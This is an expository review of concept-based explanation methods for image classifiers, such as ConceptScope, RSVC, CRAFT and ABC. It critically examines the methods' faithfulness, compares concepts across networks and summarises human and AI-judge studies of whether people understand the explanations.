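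Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in the datasets' contents caused the disagreement. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. They recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but acknowledge that few large datasets have concept labels. They tested these methods on only one scene classifier, so the size of the effect may differ for other classifiers.

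### Concepts that the network may not recognise

A probe dataset can also supply concepts that a network represents poorly or not at all. To check for this, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each concept on the features of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They measured how well each classifier ranked images with the concept above images without it, and adjusted the scores for how common the concept was. They then compared the concepts with the classes that they are supposed to explain:

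| Source of the concepts | Classes explained | Median score, concepts | Median score, classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden, which includes ADE20k and Pascal | Places365 scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB | CUB bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

Individual explanations showed the same pattern. The researchers used IBD, a method that splits a class's evidence into concept vectors and a residual, to find the five most important concepts for each of ten scenes. Every scene had at least one concept harder to learn than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

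Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, and recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. For example, a network that can't detect a toilet in a photograph can hardly use one to recognise a bathroom.

This rule seems too strict, because several unreliable cues can together give a reliable answer. If five independent cues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. A network could therefore recognise bathrooms better than any of the objects in them. The comparison also favours the classes, because their scores came from networks trained to recognise them, while the concept classifiers used features learned for another task, though features from a Places365 network made no significant difference. Still, a very low score is a good reason to doubt that the network uses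 the concept.

### Comparing datasets with one dictionary

Choosing a probe dataset that resembles the training data requires a way to compare the two. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) compares datasets using a shared list of concepts. Choi and Lim trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for ImageNet and kept the 3,103 of its 32,768 latents that seemed interpretable. These latents can then measure how strongly each concept appears in other datasets.

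ConceptScope also separates the concepts that define a class from those that merely accompany it. It hides the region where a concept is active, then shows only that region, and compares CLIP's similarity scores between the image and the class name. If $s$ is the score for the full image, $s_{-c}$ the score without concept $c$, and $s_c$ the score for concept $c$ alone, the alignment score for one image is

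$$A = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s}{s_{-c}} + \frac{s_c}{s}\right)$$

One full picture of a freight car scored 0.25. Hiding the region for "freight train" lowered the score to 0.20, and showing only that region raised it to 0.27. The two fractions are 1.25 and 1.08, so $A$ is about 1.17. The concepts for railway tracks and graffiti scored lower, so ConceptScope treats them as context. A context concept that is unusually strong in a class counts as a bias. In ImageNet, for example, about 75% of the pictures of leatherback turtles show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater.

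The dictionary worked better on some datasets than on others. Choi and Lim picked the best entry for each labelled attribute in six datasets and measured how well that entry predicted the attribute in new images. The F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection, was 0.83 for objects but only 0.57 for textures and 0.55 for emotions. For medical images, they recommend training a new dictionary.

They also tested whether the biases affect ordinary classifiers. They sorted test images by whether the defining concepts and the bias concepts were stronger or weaker than the training average. Across 34 classifiers, accuracy tended to be highest when both were strong and lowest when both were weak. The order was the same on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings. Although the concepts came from CLIP, they can predict errors in networks that weren't used to find them. This doesn't prove that the classifiers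 rely on the beach, because pictures of turtles elsewhere may be harder for another reason, such as murky water.

### One concept across four medical datasets

In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same concepts remain reliable across four collections of retinal photographs. They audited two concept detectors: MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about the picture. They did not explain a disease classifier.

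They took ten photographs from each collection, divided each one into about seven superpixels, and made 50 copies with different superpixels blacked out. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between how much of a concept's evidence was hidden and how much the system's response changed. For blood vessels, the scores were:

| Dataset | Vision-language model | MedSAM |
|---|---|---|
| HRF | 0.60 | 0.50 |
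| APTOS | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| ODIR | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| IDRiD | 0.71 | 0.41 |

The vision-language model's scores were statistically significant in all four datasets, while none of MedSAM's were. For lesions, the vision-language model scored between 0.18 and 0.45, and none of those scores were significant. The range of 0.58 to 0.71 therefore applies to one concept in one system.

The vessel result may also be partly due to anatomy. Vessels spread across the retina, so hiding more of the picture nearly always hides more vessels. A system that became less confident as the picture grew darker could score well for vessels without recognising them. A lesion may lie in a single superpixel, so its score depends more on which part is hidden. With ten images per dataset, the differences between datasets could also be due to chance.

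### One concept code for three networks

The neurons in one network's layer don't correspond in any fixed way to those in another's, so we can't compare two networks by checking whether their concepts point in the same direction. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by learning one list of concept amounts for several networks. They used three vision transformers: DINOv2, trained on images without labels; SigLIP, trained to match images with text; and a ViT trained to classify ImageNet.

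Training repeats the following steps:

1. Run the same images through all three networks and record the final-layer activations for each patch.
2. Pick one network at random. Its encoder turns its activations into a code of 6,144 concept amounts, most of them zero.
3. Give this code to three decoders, one per network. Each tries to rebuild its own network's activations.
4. Add up the three errors, then adjust the encoder and decoder of the network picked in step 2.

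If network $i$ supplies the code, the total error is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \big\lVert A^{(j)} - E^{(i)}\big(A^{(i)}\big)\, D^{(j)} \big\rVert$$

where $A^{(j)}$ contains the activations of network $j$, $E^{(i)}$ is the encoder of network $i$, and $D^{(j)}$ is the decoder of network $j$. For example, one unit of "dog face" might add (2, 0) to the activations of one network and (0, 3) to those of another. The directions differ, but the amount is the same.

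The three networks turned out to share many concepts, but how many depends on the measure. One measure is the firing entropy, which shows how evenly a concept's activity is spread over the networks:

$$\text{FE}_k = -\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_k^{(i)} \log p_k^{(i)}$$

Here $p_k^{(i)}$ is network $i$'s share of all the times concept $k$ was active. The result is 1 if all three networks activate the concept equally often, about 0.63 if two activate it equally often and the third never does, and 0 if only one activates it. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 concepts scored at or near 1, and a second group scored around 0.6.

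A concept can be active equally often in each network but on different patches. For example, it could be active on 100 patches in each network, with only 30 in common. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measured how often a concept was active in all three networks at once. For the 100 or so most important concepts, this happened 50% to 80% of the time. Overall, it happened for only 27% of DINOv2's activations, 34% of SigLIP's and 33% of the ViT's.

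The researchers conclude that the most important concepts are also the most universal, because importance and joint activity had a correlation of 0.63. Part of this correlation comes from how they measured importance. They used a concept's average contribution to rebuilding the activations, so a concept that is often active will tend to score highly on both measures. Their measure of importance also doesn't involve classification.

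Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate autoencoder for each network and counted two dictionary entries as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. They found matches for 38% of the shared concepts in the ViT's own dictionary, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's. Joint training may reveal concepts that separate training misses, as they suggest, but some of the mismatch probably arises because sparse autoencoder dictionaries differ between runs even on the same network.

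Some concepts were active almost exclusively in one network. DINOv2 had concepts for converging perspective lines, tilted views and the corners of boxes. SigLIP had one that responded to both star shapes and the printed word "star", which fits its training on images and text.

### Predicting one network's concepts from another

A shared dictionary favours concepts that several networks have in common. Kondapaneni and colleagues instead extract concepts from each network separately and ask whether the other network contains the same information. Their method, RSVC, finds ten concepts per class in each network, following CRAFT. It then trains a linear model to predict the amount of each concept in network 1 from the activations of network 2:

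$$\min_{W}\; \frac{1}{n}\lVert A_2 W - U_1 \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_1$$

$A_2$ contains network 2's activations for $n$ image patches, $U_1$ contains the concept amounts in network 1, and the last term favours predictions that use few neurons. The similarity score is the correlation between predicted and actual amounts on new images.

Matching concepts one to one would be simpler but could miss shared information. If network 1 has one concept for a dog's ears and snout, and network 2 has a separate concept for each, neither of network 2's concepts would match it well, but a linear model can add the two together.

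To test RSVC, the researchers trained two ResNet-18s on bird photographs, some with a small pink square pasted in. In the first network's training data, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of common eiders, so it helped identify the species. In the second's, it appeared on half of all pictures, so it didn't help. The second network's activations predicted the first network's pink-square concept with a similarity of about 0, but predicted two other eider concepts well.

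Kondapaneni and colleagues found that networks with natural differences were more alike. In the four pairs they compared, including a ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer, most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. Differences in pretraining affected similarity more than differences in random seed. Two copies of DINO, fine-tuned on birds with different seeds, averaged 0.89, while DINO and MAE, which share an architecture but were pretrained differently, averaged 0.80.

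Hands lifting barbells was one of the ResNet-50's concepts that did not carry over to the transformer. Predictions from the transformer were too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures of people, which suggests that it had no separate feature for hands lifting weights.

A missing concept matters only if the network that has it also uses it. RSVC checks this with a replacement test:

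1. Take the concept amounts that network 1 computes for an image.
2. Replace the amount of one concept with the prediction from network 2.
3. Rebuild network 1's activations and run the rest of network 1.
4. Compare the output with the result of using a prediction from network 1's own activations.

If an image contains 3 units of "hands" and each unit adds 2 to the barbell logit, the logit falls by 4 when network 2 predicts only 1 unit. If each unit added only 0.1, the same underprediction would lower the logit by 0.2.

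In the experiments, poor predictions changed the output more when the concept was important to network 1, and hardly at all when it was unimportant. This is largely to be expected, because the researchers calculated importance from the same final layer that produces the output. The test is still useful for individual concepts because it shows which differences affect the classification.

### How concepts change when a network learns a new task

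Adapting a network to a new task could give it new concepts or change how it uses the old ones. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied this with CLIP and MaPLe, which adapts CLIP by adding a few trainable inputs while keeping its original weights fixed, so they could use one sparse autoencoder, trained on the original CLIP, for both versions.

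They used 11 datasets. In each, MaPLe learned from a few examples of half the classes. The researchers then listed the concepts that were most active for each class before and after adaptation. These are the average numbers of concepts per trained class, with the accuracy in per cent, for four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Strong before and after | Lost | Gained | Accuracy, trained classes | Accuracy, other classes |
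|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.9 → 73.8 | 67.2 → 68.2 |
| Flowers102 | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3 → 88.1 | 69.3 → 68.4 |
| DTD, textures | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1 → 75.2 | 53.4 → 55.6 |
| EuroSAT, satellite images | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6 → 73.1 | 62.4 → 55.8 |

On Flowers102, accuracy on the trained classes rose by almost 32 points while the main concepts stayed the same. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to different classes. Suppose a photograph contains 3 units of "yellow petals" and 2 of "jagged leaves". If the class weights are (2, 1) for buttercup and (1, 2) for dandelion, the scores are 8 and 7. Changing the dandelion weights to (1, 3) raises its score to 9, so the network now predicts dandelion from the same detected concepts.

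An intervention by Lim and colleagues supports this account. They kept only the most active concepts for each class, blocked the rest, and ran the remaining layers. With the same number of concepts, MaPLe was consistently more accurate than the original CLIP. In the original CLIP, blocking each class's top concepts sharply reduced accuracy on ImageNet, while blocking a few random ones had little effect.

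The new connections did not always help with other classes. On EuroSAT, accuracy on the classes MaPLe had not trained on fell by almost 7 points. EuroSAT was also the clearest exception to the general pattern, with about four new concepts per class, perhaps because satellite images differ so much from ordinary photographs.

The method may also underestimate how many concepts are new. The autoencoder learned its dictionary from the original CLIP, so a concept that appeared only after adaptation might have no entry and would end up in the residual. Lim and colleagues tested only adaptation that leaves the original weights unchanged. Full fine-tuning, which changes them, might alter the concepts more.

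### Why a matching picture is not a matching computation

Researchers often identify a concept by the images where it is strongest, but Kondapaneni and colleagues point out that two networks may share these images while their responses to all other images are unrelated. Their linear model makes this more likely, because squared errors penalise mistakes on the largest amounts most heavily. They therefore also show the patches where the prediction was much too high or too low, which is how they found the weight plates.

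Names are even weaker evidence. For one ConceptScope entry, GPT-4o suggested "knitted fringe", while another model, LLaVA-NeXT, suggested "textured".

Even if two networks detect the same concept, they may use it differently. Suppose "stripes" has an activation of 3 in both network A and network B for a photograph of a zebra. In A, the concept has a weight of 2, so it adds 6 to the zebra logit. In B, its weight is 0, and the logit depends on the grassland in the background. The two concepts would have the same top images, the same name and an RSVC similarity of 1, but only A recognises zebras by their stripes.

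To detect this difference, we can remove the concept from each network and measure the effect on every class:

$$\Delta_{k,c}(\mathbf{x}) = y_c(\mathbf{x}) - y_c(\mathbf{x};\, u_k = 0)$$

Here $y_c(\mathbf{x})$ is the logit of class $c$ for image $\mathbf{x}$, and the second term is the logit after setting the amount of concept $k$ to zero. For the zebra, the difference is 6 in A and 0 in B. The comparison requires the same images and classes for both networks, so DINOv2 and SigLIP would first need a classifier on top. Removing random directions of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the activations rather than from removing the concept itself.

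RSVC's replacement test changes only one of the two networks, so it can show that network A depends on its stripes concept, but not whether network B depends on its own.

Even if the effects were equal, the two networks might detect the stripes differently. One might respond to parallel edges and the other to black next to white. Repainting the zebra's stripes brown and cream, then measuring the concept and the zebra logit again, would distinguish these cases.

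## Do people understand classifiers better through concepts?

A faithful explanation can still mean nothing to its reader, so researchers need to test understanding separately. The Naples group's experiments had no human participants, but several later studies did. They measured whether people recognise a concept, whether they like the explanation, and whether it helps them predict or correct the classifier.

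Suppose an explanation for "wolf" includes a concept whose example images all show snow. Anyone can recognise the snow, but many people might dislike the explanation because snow is not part of a wolf. If the classifier relies on snow, however, the concept lets people predict that it will label a husky in snow "wolf". The concept also suggests correcting the classifier by adding training pictures of wolves on grass.

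### Matching and odd-one-out tests

Zhang and colleagues tested the concepts from their ICE framework with a matching task. Participants saw an image with one region highlighted and five candidate concepts from the same class, each represented by five example images. They had to choose the concept that the region belonged to, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly. The researchers recruited 157 participants online and split them into nine groups. Each group saw concepts from one network and one extraction method, and each person answered 15 questions after five practice images.

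| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

People matched NMF's concepts more accurately than PCA's in all three settings. NMF's lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. In the task Zhang and colleagues call "task prediction", participants predicted which concept a region belonged to, not which class the network would choose. The test images came from the 10% that activated the concept most strongly, so an average photograph would probably be harder to match.

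Grobrügge and colleagues used a similar task to compare MCD and ACE with HU-MCD, which uses Segment Anything to outline concepts. Each of 41 participants answered five questions per method. They matched 70.2% of the regions correctly with HU-MCD, 42.9% with ACE and 31.2% with MCD.

Participants also marked the candidate concepts they recognised and described each in one or two words. They recognised 50.3% of MCD's concepts, about the same share as for ACE, but matched MCD's less accurately. Grobrügge and colleagues think this is because MCD's concepts within a class are similar. Someone who sees fur in three of the five candidates recognises all three but cannot tell which one is meant. When the researchers counted only concepts that a participant had described differently from the other candidates, MCD's share fell to 38.4%, while HU-MCD's fell only from 67.1% to 61.0%. A matching score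 therefore depends both on whether a concept's images belong together and on whether the concepts differ from one another.

To test CRAFT, Fel and colleagues asked 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople to find the odd one out among five image crops, four showing one concept and the fifth showing another from the same class. Experts were right 70.2% of the time and laypeople 61.1%. With the sub-concepts that CRAFT finds by factorising an earlier layer, accuracy rose to 74.8% for experts and 67.0% for laypeople, but only the laypeople's improvement was statistically significant.

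In a second test, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which of the two groups it fit better. Both experts and laypeople chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. Fel and colleagues take this as evidence that the sub-concepts are more coherent. The result is weak evidence that CRAFT splits concepts in the right places, because a narrower group of similar crops will often resemble any one of its members more than a broader group does.

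### Activation-Based Concepts

In 2026, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, tried to make concepts more coherent by choosing better image patches. ACE's superpixels and CRAFT's random crops can both cut through something the network treats as a unit. The new method, Activation-Based Concepts (ABC), selects patches according to where the network is active:

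1. Run 500 images of a class through the network and record the activation map of every channel in the last convolutional layer.
2. For each image, cluster the channels with similar maps and average each cluster. This leaves three to eight maps per image.
3. Apply SLIC to each averaged map, instead of to the photograph, at three levels of detail. Keep the segment that best captures the map's most active area.
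4. Cut the rectangle around this segment out of the photograph and run it through the network at its original shape, which avoids both padding and stretching.
5. Apply NMF to the patches' activations. Try different numbers of concepts and keep the number that makes the top 50 patches of each concept most similar on average.
6. Discard concepts whose patches have an average similarity below 0.5, and merge concepts that point in nearly the same direction.

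For "volcano" in VGG-16, the last step marked for removal a concept with no obvious theme and merged two that showed clouds and smoke. Visual-TCAV then scores the remaining concepts. In one example, VGG-16 had labelled a volcano as a traffic light. The most important concept showed traffic lights hanging from cables, and its map highlighted electricity cables in the photograph. The second most important showed cars on a road. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the training set may contain too few volcanoes near cities, which someone could test by adding such pictures and retraining the network.

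One study compared two methods, ABC and CRAFT, in a matching game. Players saw one image and chose which of three groups of five images showed the same concept. They got one point for choosing only the right group and half a point for choosing two groups that included it. Each player answered 20 questions per method. The 216 players, mostly university students, scored 94.91% on ABC's concepts and 69.33% on CRAFT's. Players with and without expertise in machine learning scored almost the same.

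Bianchi and colleagues give two likely reasons for the gap. CRAFT's random crops can include confusing images, and its default of ten concepts per class often produces several that overlap. If two of the three groups show clouds, a player may pick the wrong one even though both are easy to recognise. ABC merges overlapping concepts and discards incoherent ones, so players usually have fewer concepts to confuse. Its lead may therefore come partly from this final step rather than from better patches. Applying the same step to CRAFT's concepts would separate the two effects.

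The researchers also ran a deletion test on 5,000 images from ten classes. They blanked out the parts of each image where a concept was most active, starting with the most important concept, and measured how far the class logit fell. The curves for the two methods were similar, except that removing ABC's top concept caused a larger drop than removing CRAFT's. The gain of more than 25 points in the matching game came with only a small gain in fidelity.

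Even the larger drop for the top concept may result from merging. If CRAFT splits the evidence for "smoke" between two concepts, removing one leaves some of that evidence in the image, whereas removing a merged concept may take out more of it.

### Ratings and preferences

People's opinions of an explanation can be a poor guide to whether they understand it. Zhang and colleagues also asked their participants how confident they were and how well they understood the concepts. On ImageNet with ResNet50, people who saw PCA's concepts matched only 37.8% of them correctly but reported an average confidence of 78.3%. With NMF's concepts, accuracy was nearly twice as high, but confidence was about the same, at 77.7%. Ratings of satisfaction and completeness hardly differed either. Some ratings were clearly lower for PCA, but only on the bird images.

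Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, examined a problem with preferring coherent concepts. If a classifier labels a scene "dangerous" because a person is on a railway track, a good concept for this decision might include people walking, standing and sitting on tracks, because the danger does not depend on what they are doing. This variety would be a sign that the classifier had generalised correctly, but a reader might see it as a mistake.

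Müller showed 33 people 60 railway scenes with decisions and concepts that supposedly came from an AI system. She had made them all by hand to control how each concept differed from the scene. Each concept consisted of five image snippets. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

| Concept shown for a person walking on tracks | Type | Average rating, all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| People walking on tracks | Precise | 62.8 |
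| People doing various things on tracks | Generalisation | 54.8 |
| People standing on tracks | Wrong action | 56.6 |
| People walking in various places | Wrong relation to the tracks | 39.9 |
| People in similar clothes, without tracks | Irrelevant | 31.9 |

Generalisations scored lower than precise concepts and about the same as wrong actions, although Müller had expected them to score as high as precise concepts and higher than wrong actions. Participants did notice when the position relative to the tracks was wrong in the concept, the detail that mattered most for danger.

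Participants may not have paid attention to the actions, since they mentioned them in only 37% of their labels for the generalising concepts. They may also have assumed that the AI's task was to find the most similar pictures, judging by how often they criticised concepts for being too varied. Müller suggests that instructions explaining the value of generalisation might change the ratings.

The ratings also depended heavily on whether participants agreed with the decision. When the AI called a scene dangerous and they agreed, even irrelevant concepts averaged 44.3, higher than the 40.7 for precise concepts when they disagreed. This is partly because participants were rating the AI's work as a whole, but it means a high rating can reflect agreement with the decision rather than a helpful explanation.

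The study did not use a real classifier, so it cannot show how often concept methods produce such generalisations. It does suggest a weakness in tests of coherence. Matching games give higher scores to concepts whose pictures look alike, so they could give a low score to a concept whose pictures vary for a good reason.

### How many concepts people can handle

Some concept methods use hundreds of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people can use at once, with 125 online participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Three groups saw ten scene photographs and ticked the concepts present in each, one group from a list of 8 concepts, another from 16 and the third from 32. The software used these ticks to calculate scores for four possible classes, and participants then guessed which class the network had chosen. A fourth group saw ten example images for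 each class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Network's class predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

With 32 concepts, people took more than twice as long as with 8 and missed over 40% of the concepts in the picture. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offer little or no advantage over example images for predicting the network's output. The 4.8-point gap could easily be due to chance, since its standard error would be roughly 7 points if the four groups were about equal in size.

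The prediction figures for the concept groups are based on the class that scored highest given the concepts each participant ticked, not on the class the participant guessed. If a bed adds 3 to the score for "bedroom" and a sofa adds 2 to the score for "living room", the explanation gives "bedroom" for a photograph with both. A participant who overlooks the bed and ticks only the sofa gets scores of 0 and 2, so the result changes to "living room".

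The researchers used only photographs for which ticking the correct concepts would lead to the network's answer. A person who ticked perfectly would have scored 100%, so all the lost accuracy came from errors in recognising concepts. The experiment shows that such errors can ruin an otherwise correct explanation, but it is weaker evidence of whether people learned how the network works.

In the second part, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts after seeing how often each would correctly explain the network's predictions. The most popular choice was 16 concepts, picked by 33%, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an upper limit of 32, based mainly on these preferences. Recognition had already become worse between 8 and 16 concepts. The limit applies to the number of concepts a person has to check, so a sparse autoencoder with thousands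 of dictionary entries could stay below it by showing only the few that are active in an image.

### Predicting the classifier's answers

A more direct test teaches people with explanations, then takes the explanations away. Colin, Fel and colleagues developed such a test in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), with 1,150 online participants. People first study images together with the classifier's predictions and explanations, and try to work out the rules it follows. They then predict its answers for new images. The utility of a method compares their accuracy with that of people who trained without explanations:

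$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{average accuracy with explanations}}{\text{average accuracy without explanations}}$$

A utility of 1 means that the explanations did not help, and a lower value means that people did better without them.

The original study had eight conditions and three tasks. One task was to spot a bias in a classifier of huskies and wolves, and another was to learn how a classifier tells leaves apart by features that untrained people find hard to see. The third was to understand complex failures of a classifier that distinguishes red foxes from kit foxes. In 2023, Fel and colleagues used the same procedure to compare CRAFT and ACE with heat maps, including Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad:

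| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, example crops only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, with maps of each concept | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

For huskies and wolves, people correctly predicted 61.6% of the classifier's answers without explanations and 94.5% with CRAFT, which is the best evidence in these experiments that concepts can help people understand a classifier. Maps showing where each concept occurred in the image also helped, since utility was only 1.38 without them. A bias may be especially easy to learn from concepts because a single cue can be enough to predict most answers.

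For leaves, CRAFT had a small advantage over heat maps, with an average accuracy of 86.1% compared with 85.0% for SmoothGrad. For foxes, accuracy fell from 59.9% without explanations to 52.2% with CRAFT, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. None of the methods tested improved accuracy on this task, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge that it needs more work. It is also the task closest to correcting a classifier, which requires understanding why the classifier fails.

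ACE's results show that recognising concepts is not enough to predict a classifier's decisions well. People found ACE's concepts coherent in Ghorbani and colleagues' odd-one-out test. But in all three of these tasks, ACE helped people predict the classifier less than Grad-CAM did, even though Grad-CAM shows only where the network responded. The concepts that people recognise easily may not be the ones that decide the difficult cases.

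### Using multimodal models as judges

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to replace participants with AI models. Karadag, Oklan and colleagues did this for concept bottleneck models in *CBX-Bench* (August 2026). They first collected human judgments on 300 images from three datasets. Participants saw an image, its true class, and the predicted class and top five concepts from each of two bottleneck models. They chose the more useful explanation or marked the two as equally good or equally bad. Three people judged each of 900 pairs, for a total of 2,700 judgments.

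People often disagreed. All three gave the same answer for only 31.4% of the pairs, counting both kinds of tie as one answer, and 12.1% had no majority answer.

Karadag and colleagues then had five small multimodal models rate each explanation separately from 1 to 9. The benchmark adds the five ratings and rescales the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

$$q = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4 + s_5 - 5}{40}$$

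For example, ratings of 6, 7, 5, 8 and 6 add up to 32, so the score is 27/40, or about 0.68. The researchers also tried showing a model both explanations at once, but swapping their order changed its choice in 17% to 33% of comparisons.

The summed ratings agreed with 70.7% of the human preferences on images where people had a clear favourite in every pair, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement rose to 83.3% where people were also unanimous, but that figure probably comes from only eight images, because the percentages for the three datasets fit 4 of 6, 8 of 9 and 8 of 9 comparisons. When ties counted too, agreement was 56.9%, against 34.9% by chance, and the best single model did slightly better than all five together.

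The researchers also used the same human judgments to choose this scoring method from several alternatives, so its agreement with new judgments could be somewhat lower.

This level of agreement may be enough to detect large differences between bottleneck models. On ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, the scores ranged from 0.74 for CaBM, which predicts classes from image captions, to 0.37 for V2C-CBM. V2C-CBM nevertheless had the highest classification accuracy. On Places365, the three models scored 0.605, 0.596 and 0.582. These scores are too close to rank the models, because the judges often disagree with people.

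Even perfect agreement between the AI judges and the participants would show only that the judges could predict which explanations people prefer. Neither group saw how the bottleneck model had computed its answer. The judges' instructions define "Concept Faithfulness" as whether the weights are plausible. A model with concept leakage could therefore still get a high score if its concept names looked sensible. Karadag and colleagues accept that a high rank does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

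The scoring could penalise faithful explanations, because the judges are instructed to consider whether the concepts are relevant to the predicted class. If a classifier recognised invoices by an identification code in the corner of the page, an explanation that named the code might score lower than one that listed "prices" and "company logo". Yet only the explanation that named the code would help someone predict what happens when the code is missing.
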